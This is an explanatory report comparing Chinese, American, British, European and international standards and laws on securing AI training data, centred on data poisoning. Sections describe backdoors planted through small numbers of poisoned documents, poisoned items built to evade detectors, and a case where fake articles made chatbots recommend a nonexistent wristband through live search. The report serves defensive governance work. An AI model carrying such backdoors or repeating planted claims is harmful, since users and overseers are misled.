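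Regulators act against AI companies mostly over their products and the content those products generate. In spring 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a four-month campaign that included checks on models' registration and safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). It was the second such campaign in two years, and MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among the new targets.

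Merits & Tree summarises the results of the first phase, which the regulator published in July. The authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content, but only nine open-source datasets. The figures do not show how many cases involved poisoned training data or whether anyone checked a provider against GB/T 45652.

According to the same announcement, DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, has built anomaly detection into its collection and preparation of data. Clause 4(n) recommends this kind of measure, so some companies may go further than the standard requires. How well it works is uncertain, since Koh and colleagues designed poisoned data that gets past detectors of this type.

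Binding rules may be stricter than the standard on data poisoning. China's measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft required providers to clean and label their training data and to prevent data poisoning, according to GMT8 Press' *When providers carry out activities such as pre-training and optimization training* (2025). If the final measures kept that wording, a company that trains a companion chatbot has a legal duty to prevent poisoning, while GB/T 45652 makes checking for it optional.

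## China's guidance on the security of AI applications

GB/T 45652 covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. Many hospitals, banks and schools buy a model from such a company and adapt it for their own work. In January 2026, TC260 drafted separate guidance for them, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* ("Guidelines for the security of AI applications: general principles"). It applies to AI applications in every industry, including AI that controls machines. Two big state banks, the national health commission's statistics centre, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud helped write it. It is a practice guide, which has less formal standing than a recommended standard.

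It is unclear whether TC260 has finished the guidance, but it has finished two companion documents. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* reports that guidelines on ethics came out on 19 May 2026 and create no new rules. A guide for individual users followed on 24 August, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. A final version of the general guidance would probably refer to newer documents than the January draft does and may word or number the clauses differently.

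### Stages, risk levels and maturity

The draft divides the life of an application into seven stages, most of which involve training data in some way.

| Stage | Main task | Connection with training data |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify risks and assess the organisations involved | Record the choice of data sources |
| Design and development | Build or adapt the model | Choose, trace, clean and label the data |
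| Verification | Test the system against its security goals | Look for backdoors if the application involves major decisions |
| Deployment | Install the system and control access | Check third-party tools for known flaws and planted backdoors |
| Operation and monitoring | Watch inputs and outputs | No specific rule |
| Continued evaluation | Repeat the tests every year and after changes in risk | Return to planning if the protections fail after a major change or incident |
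| Retirement | Shut the system down safely | Destroy training data and model files, except what the organisation needs to archive |

For the first task, identifying risks, the draft refers to the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that TC260 published in September 2025. The framework divides risks into three groups: flaws in the technology itself, risks from using it, and wider effects on society. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three groups and lists seven risks from data, including unclear sources, badly trained annotators, poisoning, and synthetic data that amplifies earlier errors.

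The organisation then gives the application one of five risk levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The January draft referred to national standards for the grading method without naming any, and TC260 published a draft of such a standard on 15 July. According to Dezan Shira & Associates' China Briefing, an assessor looks at where the application runs, what task it does and how capable it is, then weighs the probability of harm against its severity. The strictest result decides the level. A hospital chatbot that only gives visiting hours would presumably rate low, while a system that looks for tumours would rate much higher, even if both used the same purchased model.

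China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments on the grading standard, which would leave the consultation open for 14 months. The year may be a typing error, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication, a common consultation length for Chinese standards.

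Every organisation that builds, deploys or runs the application also needs a maturity rating for its ability to manage AI security. If R is the application's risk level and Mᵢ the rating of organisation i, the rule is

Mᵢ ≥ R for every i

Suppose a tumour detector is at level 4, its supplier has a rating of 5 and the hospital has a rating of 3. The supplier's higher rating does not make up for the hospital's lower one, so the hospital has to improve or let a more capable organisation run the system.

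The draft defines data providers as a separate role but leaves them out of this rule. A company that only supplies training data therefore needs no rating, although the theft from Mercor showed how much such a company can lose. The rules for training data are also the same at all five levels. The draft requires more mature organisations behind an extraordinarily risky application, but not stricter cleaning of its data.

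### The clauses on training data

Clause 6.2(c) covers how to choose, combine and trace data sources, for new models and for purchased ones that an organisation adapts. It refers to GB/T 45654, the standard for generative AI services.

Clause 6.2(d) of the draft guidance calls for cross-labelling, in which more than one person labels the same item, and for audits of the results. The annotation standard does not require a second annotator for each item, so the guidance is stricter on this point. The guidance also misnumbers the annotation standard as GB/T 45652. The correct number, GB/T 45674, appears in the draft's list of references.

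Clause 6.2(e) calls for "cleaning and filtering" of every type of training data, above all to remove illegal and undesirable information and private personal details. It also calls for "effective security checks" on data sources to prevent poisoning. The clause does not explain how to do either, and refers to GB/T 45652 for the details.

That reference extends the use of GB/T 45652 to organisations that the standard does not directly cover. For example, a hospital whose system serves only its own doctors does not offer generative AI to the public, so the standard does not directly apply, but under the guidance the hospital should still consult it.

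On poisoning, the guidance refers to GB/T 45652, which recommends testing the data, but organisations can skip the tests and still pass the standard's audit. The guidance itself calls for checks on data sources, which might reveal that a website has changed hands. An organisation would need both source checks and data tests, since a trusted annotator can poison data from a respectable source.

### A hospital with a purchased model

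Suppose a hospital buys an image model and fine-tunes it on 2,000 of its own CT scans to find tumours. Under the draft's definitions, the supplier is a builder. The hospital is a builder too, because it adjusts the model, and it also provides data and runs the system. The draft does not assign each clause to one party, but these roles suggest the following division.

| Task | Who does it | What the hospital can check |
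|---|---|---|
| Choosing and cleaning the pre-training data | Supplier | Only the records that the supplier shares |
| Checking the supplier's labels | Supplier | Usually nothing, without access to the data |
| Cleaning and labelling the 2,000 scans | Hospital | Every scan and label |
| Testing the adapted model | Hospital, perhaps with the supplier | Its behaviour on the scans the testers try |
| Reaching the required maturity | Both | The supplier's rating |

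The hospital has the least information about the pre-training data. Under the draft, organisations should record their choice of data sources so that investigators can trace responsibility after a serious incident, but suppliers do not have to show those records to customers. A maturity rating cannot replace the records, because a well-run company can still buy a poisoned dataset. A hospital with enough bargaining power could use the contract to require a list of sources, their hashes and the results of a GB/T 45652 audit.

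The data used to pre-train a medical imaging model may have little to do with medicine. *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026), the Chinese science ministry's ethics guidance on AI research with medical images, defines pre-training data to include large datasets from outside medical imaging. If the supplier began with a public list of web images, the hospital's model could inherit the lapsed-domain problem that Carlini and colleagues described, even if the hospital prepares its own scans carefully.

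The hospital can also test the finished model, though ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor. The draft prescribes a search for backdoors only where an application involves major decisions, a term it does not define. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports that TC260's June 2026 draft for healthcare requires doctors to make the medical decisions and allows AI only to assist them. An application that assists with diagnosis still seems to involve major decisions, since a missed tumour can determine what the doctor decides, but a supplier might argue that its model decides nothing. TC260 could easily settle the matter by naming diagnosis as an example of a major decision.

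Checking the hospital's own data is more manageable. GB/T 45652 calls for auditing a random sample of 4,000 items, twice as many as the hospital has, so its staff might as well check every scan. They would also have to look for wrong diagnoses, which are a greater danger than the harmful content listed in the standard, since that list hardly applies to CT scans. Guan Xiaohong of Xi'an Jiaotong University told China Youth Daily that research has found corrupting 2–3% of the data can make a model confuse wolves and sheep. For this hospital, that would be only 40 to 60 scans. Cross-labelling should catch many careless mistakes, but it cannot determine the correct label for scans that need a pathology test.

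Medical guidance adds duties that the general draft does not spell out. According to 刘 (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, the science ministry's guidance asks researchers to:

- use datasets with clear sources and keep their use traceable
- remove identities so thoroughly that nobody can restore them
- let patients withdraw permission to use their data
- be careful about training on synthetic data
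- repeat tests across different devices, hospitals and groups of patients

The second and third duties are hard to combine. Once the hospital has irreversibly removed a patient's identity from a scan, it may be unable to find that scan if the patient withdraws permission. It could keep a protected list linking patients to scans, but someone with the list could restore the identities. In practice, patients may be able to withdraw permission only before their scans are de-identified. The tests in other hospitals can reveal that a model learned a feature of one hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

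### Six sector documents

TC260 plans to add sector-specific rules, which organisations would follow alongside the general guidance. On 18 July 2026, its working group on AI security discussed documents for broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reports that members voted on moving all six to the consultation stage and that public consultation was about to begin. It is unclear whether TC260 has since opened the consultation or finished any of the six documents.

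The documents are national technical guidance, separate from the practice guides for healthcare and education that TC260 released for comment in June. A hospital could therefore have two TC260 documents on medical AI besides the general guidance, and would need to know which takes precedence if they differ. China Briefing also mentions calls in July for participants to help draft the finance, healthcare and broadcasting documents, which suggests those texts could still change considerably.

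These voluntary documents can still affect what organisations buy. China Briefing expects that state-owned companies and regulated sectors may require suppliers to follow the grading standard before any law does. If public hospitals also required suppliers to follow the sector documents, suppliers would have a commercial reason to open their data records.

### The wristband that did not exist

In *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展*, Chen Bing and Wang Bingjiao (2026) recount a case shown on China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme in March 2026. A marketing company invented a smart wristband and its features, generated more than ten articles promoting it and published them online. Within two hours, several leading chatbots were citing the articles and recommending the wristband to users.

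The company was selling generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing material so that chatbots are more likely to use it in their answers. It worked through live web search:

1. A user asks the chatbot about wristbands.
2. A search program finds pages that seem relevant, including the fake articles.
3. The program adds text from those pages to the user's question.
4. The model writes an answer from the combined text.

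None of these steps changes the model's parameters. Developers had trained the models before the articles existed, so even perfect cleaning of the training data could not have stopped the trick.

The invented wristband was also an easy case because nobody else had written about it, so there were no genuine reviews for the search program to find. A company spreading a false claim about a famous phone would have to compete with thousands of other pages. A chatbot could have avoided the mistake by looking for independent evidence that the wristband existed, such as a listing from an established shop. Counting articles would not have helped, because one company had written them all.

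| | Poisoned training data | Poisoned search results |
|---|---|---|
| When false text reaches the model | During training | When a user asks a question |
| What it changes | The model's parameters | The text from which the model answers |
| Example of the amount needed | 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor | More than ten articles for the wristband |
| How to remove it | Retrain the model, or fine-tune it and test again | Exclude the pages from search |
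| Main defences | Filtering and records of origin | Choosing reliable sources and cross-checking |

The same method could do more harm in medicine. The legal scholar Gao Yandong warns in China Youth Daily that a drug company could make its marketing look authoritative so that chatbots recommend its product when patients ask what to take. Carefully labelled CT scans will not protect a hospital chatbot that searches the open web. Limiting its searches to a checked drug database would help much more.

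### One name for both problems

Chinese officials and journalists often use 投毒 ("poisoning") for both kinds of attack. *治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, defines "AI poisoning" as mixing malicious or false data into a model's training data. It gives mass-produced fake web pages as an example and blames GEO tools for making the practice cheap. Most of the technical remedies it suggests, such as stricter data screening and anomaly detection, suit training data better than live search.

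According to the same commentary, "AI data poisoning" is a main target of the internet regulator's 2026 campaign. People use the term broadly, so the campaign probably covers marketing companies like the one in the broadcast as well as people who tamper with datasets. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan tells China Youth Daily that ordinary online promotion remains lawful, but using technical means to make AI produce false information is not. By that test the wristband campaign was clearly unlawful, though much GEO work will be harder to judge. Gao adds that GEO can disguise advertising as a neutral answer, which breaks China's rule that internet advertisements must be recognisable.

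TC260's descriptions of data poisoning have become broader. The January draft takes its definition from Framework 2.0, under which an attacker alters data or adds false data to "pollute" a model's probability distribution, making the model less accurate and credible. This definition fits training data better than web search, and it fits backdoors badly because they can leave ordinary accuracy intact. In Framework 3.0, TC260 counts as poisoning both changes to training data that affect the model's parameters and changes to web sources, knowledge bases or an AI agent's stored memory while the system is running.

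The draft guidance has no comparable rule for web searches. Its definition of a data provider includes anyone who supplies outside material for a running system. Its clauses on operation call for monitoring inputs and protecting against malicious ones. But a fake product review contains no attack code or hidden instructions, so a monitor built to catch those would probably let it through. An organisation could comply fully with clause 6.2(e) and still run a chatbot that recommends the wristband.

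Fake articles can also become training data if they are still online at the next crawl. Gao warns of a vicious circle in which developers retrain models on false GEO material. Cleaning could help, though well-written advertising may pass a quality filter. A developer who has kept the web address of each item can at least remove the wristband articles once someone has exposed them.

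## American, British and international security standards

Official documents from outside China contain few numbers about training data. They mostly list steps for organisations to take and records to keep, and leave organisations to decide how clean the data has to be.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA wrote its guidance on AI data security with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, government departments and operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations often buy their data or models, so much of the advice is about what to demand from a supplier.

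The agencies recommend ten steps:

1. Use reliable sources, and log where data came from and how it moves through the system.
2. Check hashes to detect changes during storage and transfer.
3. Sign the original data digitally, and have anyone who revises it sign the new version.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure that isolates sensitive operations.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access to match.
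6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Keep it on certified storage devices.
8. Use privacy techniques such as masking personal details or adding noise.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep repeating the risk assessment.

Apart from the choice of sources in step 1, the steps mostly protect data that an organisation already holds, and a bank could apply nearly all of them to its customer records. They do not address a web page that was already false when the crawler fetched it. The agencies deal with that problem separately, under three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

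### What curators and buyers should do

Under the supply-chain advice, curators, the people who compile datasets for others, should be able to certify when they publish a dataset that, to the best of their ability, it contains no malicious or inaccurate material. Curators who publish a list of links, as LAION did, should also attach a hash to every item, download the items again from time to time, and remove or flag any that have changed.

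No curator of a large web dataset could honestly give that certificate without relying heavily on the phrase "to the best of their ability". LAION-5B, for example, has billions of links, and even well-known test sets contain wrong labels. Buyers, meanwhile, should consider requiring a certificate that a supplier's systems are free from *known* compromised data. This is a much weaker promise, because a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can truthfully make it.

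For Wikipedia and similar sites, the agencies suggest copying articles in random order or holding back edits until volunteers have reviewed them. Either change would make the timed edits that Carlini and colleagues described much harder, though the agencies concede that reviewers may miss a subtle malicious edit.

General web crawls have neither a curator nor an original version to compare with. For these, the agencies recommend relying on consensus, such as trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. The developer would have to count the copies before deduplication removes them, and would lose any page that nobody had copied, such as a bicycle shop's repair guide. Counting sites can also be misleading, since one company can publish on many sites.

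The agencies say that organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until there is a system for establishing trust in it. If smaller developers followed this advice strictly, many could not pre-train on web text.

After receiving the data, the buyer should keep it in a signed database and check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the buyer should stop the run and search the whole database for changes. This would help a customer of a contractor like Mercor, provided the customer signed the data before an intruder could reach it.

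### Advice on poisoned and drifting data

The NSA and its partners recommend countering maliciously modified data with anomaly detection, filtering before every training or fine-tuning run, and groups of models that vote, as in Levine and Feizi's method. They don't discuss poisoned items designed to look normal, like those Koh and colleagues created.

When the poisoned items are few, the agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber them, so that the model "forgets" them. This advice looks doubtful because extra clean text did not stop the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments later that year. It probably works better against false medical claims than against hidden triggers.

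Data drift is a change in the input that a finished system receives. For example, a supplier may start sending distances in kilometres to a model trained on miles. Operators should monitor the system and retrain it on current data. As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that slow changes suggest drift and sudden ones suggest tampering.

The rule works for crude sabotage, but a backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged, so there may be no change to notice. An attacker can also poison the data gradually. Retraining to correct drift creates another opportunity to poison the model, which is a good reason to protect new data and user feedback as carefully as the original training data, as the agencies insist.

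### NIST's advice and unfinished drafts

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and suggests access controls, data checks and records of origin to reduce the risk. Poisoning attacks on availability are the easiest to notice because they lower a model's ordinary test scores. Researchers have proposed many defences against backdoors, but designed most of them for image classifiers and fixed triggers, such as the same small patch on every picture. Their success in those settings is therefore weak evidence that they would protect a language model.

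NIST gives more practical advice in SP 800-218A, a profile for the secure development of generative AI that it published in July 2024. It advises developers to:

- analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, uniformity and tampering before using it
- track where data came from, and list the data whose origin they don't know
- include examples of attacks in the training and test data

This advice on poisoning is much the same as clause 4(n) of China's GB/T 45652, and it is also voluntary. The list of data with no known origin is a sensible addition because, after someone reports an attack, the developer can see at once how much of the data it cannot trace.

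Two newer NIST projects are still unfinished. One adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security measures for ordinary computer systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* plans five "overlays", each of which selects and adjusts measures from the catalogue for one situation:

- adapting and using generative AI
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- running a single AI agent
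- running several agents together
- developing AI

The overlay for developers matters most for training data. NIST (2025) explains that mapping the catalogue to the practices in SP 800-218A would let developers build on their existing security routines. But by 20 October 2026 the project had produced only a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. That day's update replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use the new term, though older documents keep their names.

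The other project applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. It covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first of these includes protecting training data. The public could comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller draft for later that year. The project's page, now renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, lists three working sessions in April and May and still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". Developers who want finished NIST advice on preparing training data therefore still have to rely mainly on the 2024 profile.

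### How a British code became a European standard

The UK government consulted the public on a proposed code for AI security between May and August 2024, and Britain had a formal standard within two years. According to the government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents supported the plan. The government then added a principle on disposing of models and transferring ownership of training data. It also added "data custodians", the organisations that control permission to use data and protect its integrity.

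The UK government published the final version of its code on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary, but it distinguishes requirements from recommendations, as GB/T 45652 does. The *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) explains that officials would submit the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, as the basis for a global standard. The government promised to update its code to match the ETSI standard.

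ETSI published the first version of its AI security standard in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and adopted a revised version as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The ETSI (2026) announcement describes 13 principles in five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. The standard is voluntary, like a Chinese recommended standard.

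### The data provisions of EN 304 223

ETSI took over the British provisions on data almost word for word. Three of them matter most for preparing training data:

- Anyone who builds or runs a system, or controls its data, "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs". They must do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback.
- Poisoned data will probably come to light only after training, "if at all", so developers "shall document how they obtained the public training data". They must also record where it came from and how the model uses it.
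- The records should include at least the source, such as "the URL of the scraped page", and the date and time of collection.

The provision on public data in EN 304 223 is meant for cases where filters miss poisoned data and someone reports it later. The standard recommends recording the address and collection date, but requires only a general account of where public data came from. The metadata rule in GB/T 45652 requires the address for each item but leaves out the date. The ideal rule would require both for each item.

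The requirement to apply "sanitisation" also covers poisoned data in principle, since ETSI defines the term to include removing malicious content. But the standard doesn't specify a method, sample size or required result, so a developer could claim to have complied after filtering its data with a short keyword list.

Several other provisions would help in cases described earlier:

- Developers and operators must test released models again before using them, so a hospital could not rely entirely on its supplier's results.
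- Developers must keep training data that isn't public inside their training and development environments.
- Operators should search their logs for unexpected behaviour that may come from poisoning.
- Developers must publish hashes for any model components they share. The standard has no such rule for datasets.

A contractor such as Mercor would probably count as a data custodian and so have to protect training data against unauthorised access. This is an improvement on TC260's draft guidance for AI applications, which doesn't require data suppliers to have a security rating.

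### Eighteen scores for a dataset

In May 2026, another ETSI committee published formulas for 18 measures of data quality in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (ETSI, 2026). Some are familiar, such as the share of values that are present and the share of records that are duplicates. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) groups the measures under basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy.

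ETSI tried the formulas on two public datasets. The first has 20,631 rows of readings from 100 simulated aircraft engines, and NASA created it for research on predicting failures. The second has 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and researchers use it to train models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset | Measure | Result | What ETSI checked |
|---|---|---|---|
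| Engines | Completeness | 100% | Every value |
| Engines | Accuracy | 100% | 192 readings from one sensor |
| Engines | Timeliness | 99.4% | 1,000 simulated deliveries |
| Engines | Traceability | 75% | Four items in the documentation |
| Census | Completeness | 99.1% | Missing values in three columns |
| Census | Label quality | 100% | 153 records |
| Census | Representation bias | 0.36 | High earners among women and men |
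| Census | Anonymity | k = 1 | Age, race, sex and country |
| Census | Confidentiality | 0% | Masking or encryption |

The anonymity measure, k, is the size of the smallest group of people who share the same details. The risk of identifying someone in that group is

R = 1 / k

With k = 1, at least one person in the census data has a unique combination of age, race, sex and country, so the risk for that person is 100%. The patient's birth date and home town posed the same problem, and calculating k gives developers a simple way to look for it in tables. The measure is much harder to use on ordinary text, where identifying details can appear anywhere and in any wording.

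The bias figure compares how often two groups have the favourable outcome:

10.9% of women / 30.6% of men ≈ 0.36

ETSI notes that people often treat a value below 0.8 as evidence of possible bias. However, the census may have recorded real incomes correctly. Readers cannot tell from the ratio whether a dataset is distorted or accurately records an unequal society, although a hiring tool trained on either could treat women unfairly. The ratio also doesn't show that women make up only a third of the records, because it would be the same if they made up half.

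The perfect scores also need careful interpretation. ETSI calculated the acceptable range for the engine sensor from the average and spread of the sensor's own readings, so if the sensor always read slightly too high, the range would shift up too and the score would still be 100%. The label check covered only the people with capital gains of more than 50,000 dollars, about 0.5% of the records, whose total income was obviously above the limit. The score of zero for confidentiality is less worrying because the census data is public.

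None of the 18 measures is for poisoning. The one called integrity sounds closest, but ETSI uses the word differently from security engineers:

integrity = (completeness + accuracy + consistency) / 3

If an intruder changes a preference score from −2 to 2, the dataset keeps its full integrity score because the value is present, within the permitted range and consistent with the format. A hash would detect the change.

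The label-quality formula is more likely to detect tampering, since it compares labels with answers from experts. But if a dishonest annotator reversed 0.5% of the labels, the score would fall by only about half a point, which most developers would attribute to honest mistakes.

ETSI presents the formulas as groundwork for a later specification with standard test methods. Until then, data owners can calculate and publish their own scores. Buyers would still learn more from these than from a statement that the data is "high quality", especially if owners also reported which records they had checked.

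### ISO/IEC 27090

The newest international document is ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). It covers threats specific to AI throughout a system's life.

According to the official abstract, quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard offers guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats such as data poisoning and model theft. The abstract lists training data among the things to protect and states that established cybersecurity practices remain essential. The Mercor and Hugging Face break-ins support that last point, since the attackers used stolen passwords and unsafe code rather than techniques specific to AI. ISO (2025) described the draft as suitable for organisations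 of every type and size that develop or use AI.

The document gives guidance, not requirements, so a company cannot pass or fail it. Its main benefit may be a shared vocabulary, which a European buyer and an Asian supplier could use when agreeing on how a contract should cover poisoning.

### Process duties or numbers

Most of these documents require or recommend processes such as checking data and keeping records, but set no numerical threshold that the data must meet. The NSA and its partners consider it "currently impractical" to prescribe exact methods because filtering web-scale data is still a research problem, and they call the work a best-effort endeavour. Official documents take years to revise, so a rule that named today's best detector could soon oblige developers to use an outdated one.

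Fixed percentages, like those in the GB/T 45652 audit, do little against poisoned data that is rare or looks harmless, and a developer may stop cleaning once it reaches the required figure. Records of where data came from remain useful against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. GB/T 45652 itself sets percentages only for content that people can recognise, and uses process requirements for the rest.

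A counterargument is that process duties are hard to verify. Two developers can both report that they "applied checks and sanitisation" when one spent months on it and the other ran a word list overnight. Their logs record that a filter ran but not what it missed. An inspection can also become outdated when the model changes. ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automatic, continuous assessment. But more frequent checks help only if there is something meaningful to measure.

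How serious this objection is depends on the duty. Record-keeping is fairly easy to verify. An assessor can pick 300 items at random and ask for the address and collection date of each. If only 99% of all items had these records, the chance of finding all 300 would be

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

so a perfect result is good evidence that nearly all the data has them.

Filtering is much harder to verify from documents alone. The NSA and its partners would ideally like curators and model providers to support their claims with evidence, such as test results. An assessor could produce that evidence by secretly planting test items in the data, which would also strengthen the audit in GB/T 45652. If the assessor planted 300, a filter that caught only 99% of such items would have a 5% chance of finding them all. The test would measure the filter's detection rate instead of the amount of poison in the data, so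 it would work however rare real poison was. The assessor should also count false positives, because a filter that rejected everything would find every planted item. The test would not show whether the filter stops other kinds of attack, but it would expose a developer whose filter barely works.

None of the documents below requires such a test. The table compares what they say about detecting poison with the rules in China's standard.

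| Document | Detecting poisoned data | Numerical threshold | Who checks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45652 (China) | Advised | 96% by hand and 98% by machine, for risky content only | The provider or an outside organisation | No, but useful for the filing system |
| Joint guidance of May 2025 | Advised | None | Buyers, partly through suppliers' certificates | No |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Advised | None | The developer | No |
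| British code and EN 304 223 | No specific test, but "checks and sanitisation" required | None | Developers and operators, with independent security testers advised | No, unless a law or contract relies on it |
| ETSI's 18 measures | Absent | Example values only | The data owner | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advised | None in its published scope | The organisation itself | No |

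## How these standards fit into data governance law

Nearly all of these standards are voluntary, but a company that ignores one can still lose a customer, a product launch or a lawsuit, depending on how laws, regulators and contracts use the standard.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

China's rules on marking AI-generated content require services to comply with mandatory national standards. Chinese standards on training data are only recommended, and they have practical effect mainly through the filing system for generative AI services.

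The EU mostly relies on a presumption of conformity, which takes four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for particular articles of a law.
2. Experts draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with those articles, unless they find evidence to the contrary.

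A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show compliance another way. The presumption of compliance is also narrow. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the quality management standard addresses only Article 17 of the EU's AI Act. A company could follow it perfectly and still train on bad data. Codes of practice give no presumption of compliance under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. However, providers of general-purpose models may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

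Contracts can make any standard binding between two companies. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it, setting out the information and technical access that the provider needs. The provider could use that agreement to demand the results of a GB/T 45652 audit or compliance with ETSI's EN 304 223. Suppliers who publish free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. A developer who takes a public dataset from Hugging Face will therefore probably get only the records about it that the uploader chose to publish.

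The amended Act also helps a customer who turns a purchased system into a high-risk one, as a hospital might by adapting an image model to find tumours. The original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. TC260's draft guidance gives the customer no equivalent right to this help.

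### What the EU AI Act requires of training data

The AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its strictest data rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses such as hiring, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

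Article 10 requires providers of these systems to govern their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Their practices must cover, among other things:

- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it
- preparation steps, including annotation, labelling, cleaning and updating
- the assumptions behind the data, and whether there is enough of it
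- possible biases, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them
- gaps in the data and how to deal with them

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It sets no numerical limit on errors, so each provider, whether of a hiring tool or a tumour detector, must decide how many wrong labels are acceptable and justify that decision.

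Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. The protection must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It must also address the poisoning of pre-trained components, so a hospital's supplier could not ignore the web images used to train its base model. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument. A provider that trains only on its own records might claim that it doesn't need these measures because no outsider can reach the records, although a labelling contractor or an intruder could.

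A new Article 42(3) repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covers only passwords and software updates should therefore not be enough to show that a system meets the requirements on data poisoning.

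The July amendments link data cleaning to a ban for the first time. The European Union now prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not built for this purpose, the ban applies only where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists data cleaning as a possible safeguard, along with refusal training and output filters. Cleaning alone may well be inadequate, since Creţu and colleagues found that removing images of children from training data gave little protection, especially for open-weight models.

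### General-purpose models

Large language models have separate duties under Article 53. Three of them require the provider to describe its training data.

| Document | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Type and origin of the data, cleaning and filtering, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and bias | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
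| Information for companies that build on the model | Type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated it | Those companies |
| Summary of training content | The main sources, in a set format | The public |

Providers must also have a copyright policy that respects owners' refusals. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two documents unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure.

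None of these duties mentions data poisoning. The Act's explicit rule on poisoning applies to a high-risk hiring tool trained on a company's own files, but not to a chatbot trained on billions of web pages that strangers can edit. A careful provider would still treat poisoning as a systemic risk or a cybersecurity problem. A company that builds a high-risk system on the chatbot must deal with poisoned components under Article 15(5), but it has far less information about the web data than the chatbot's developer does.

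### Later dates and unfinished standards

The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 15.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
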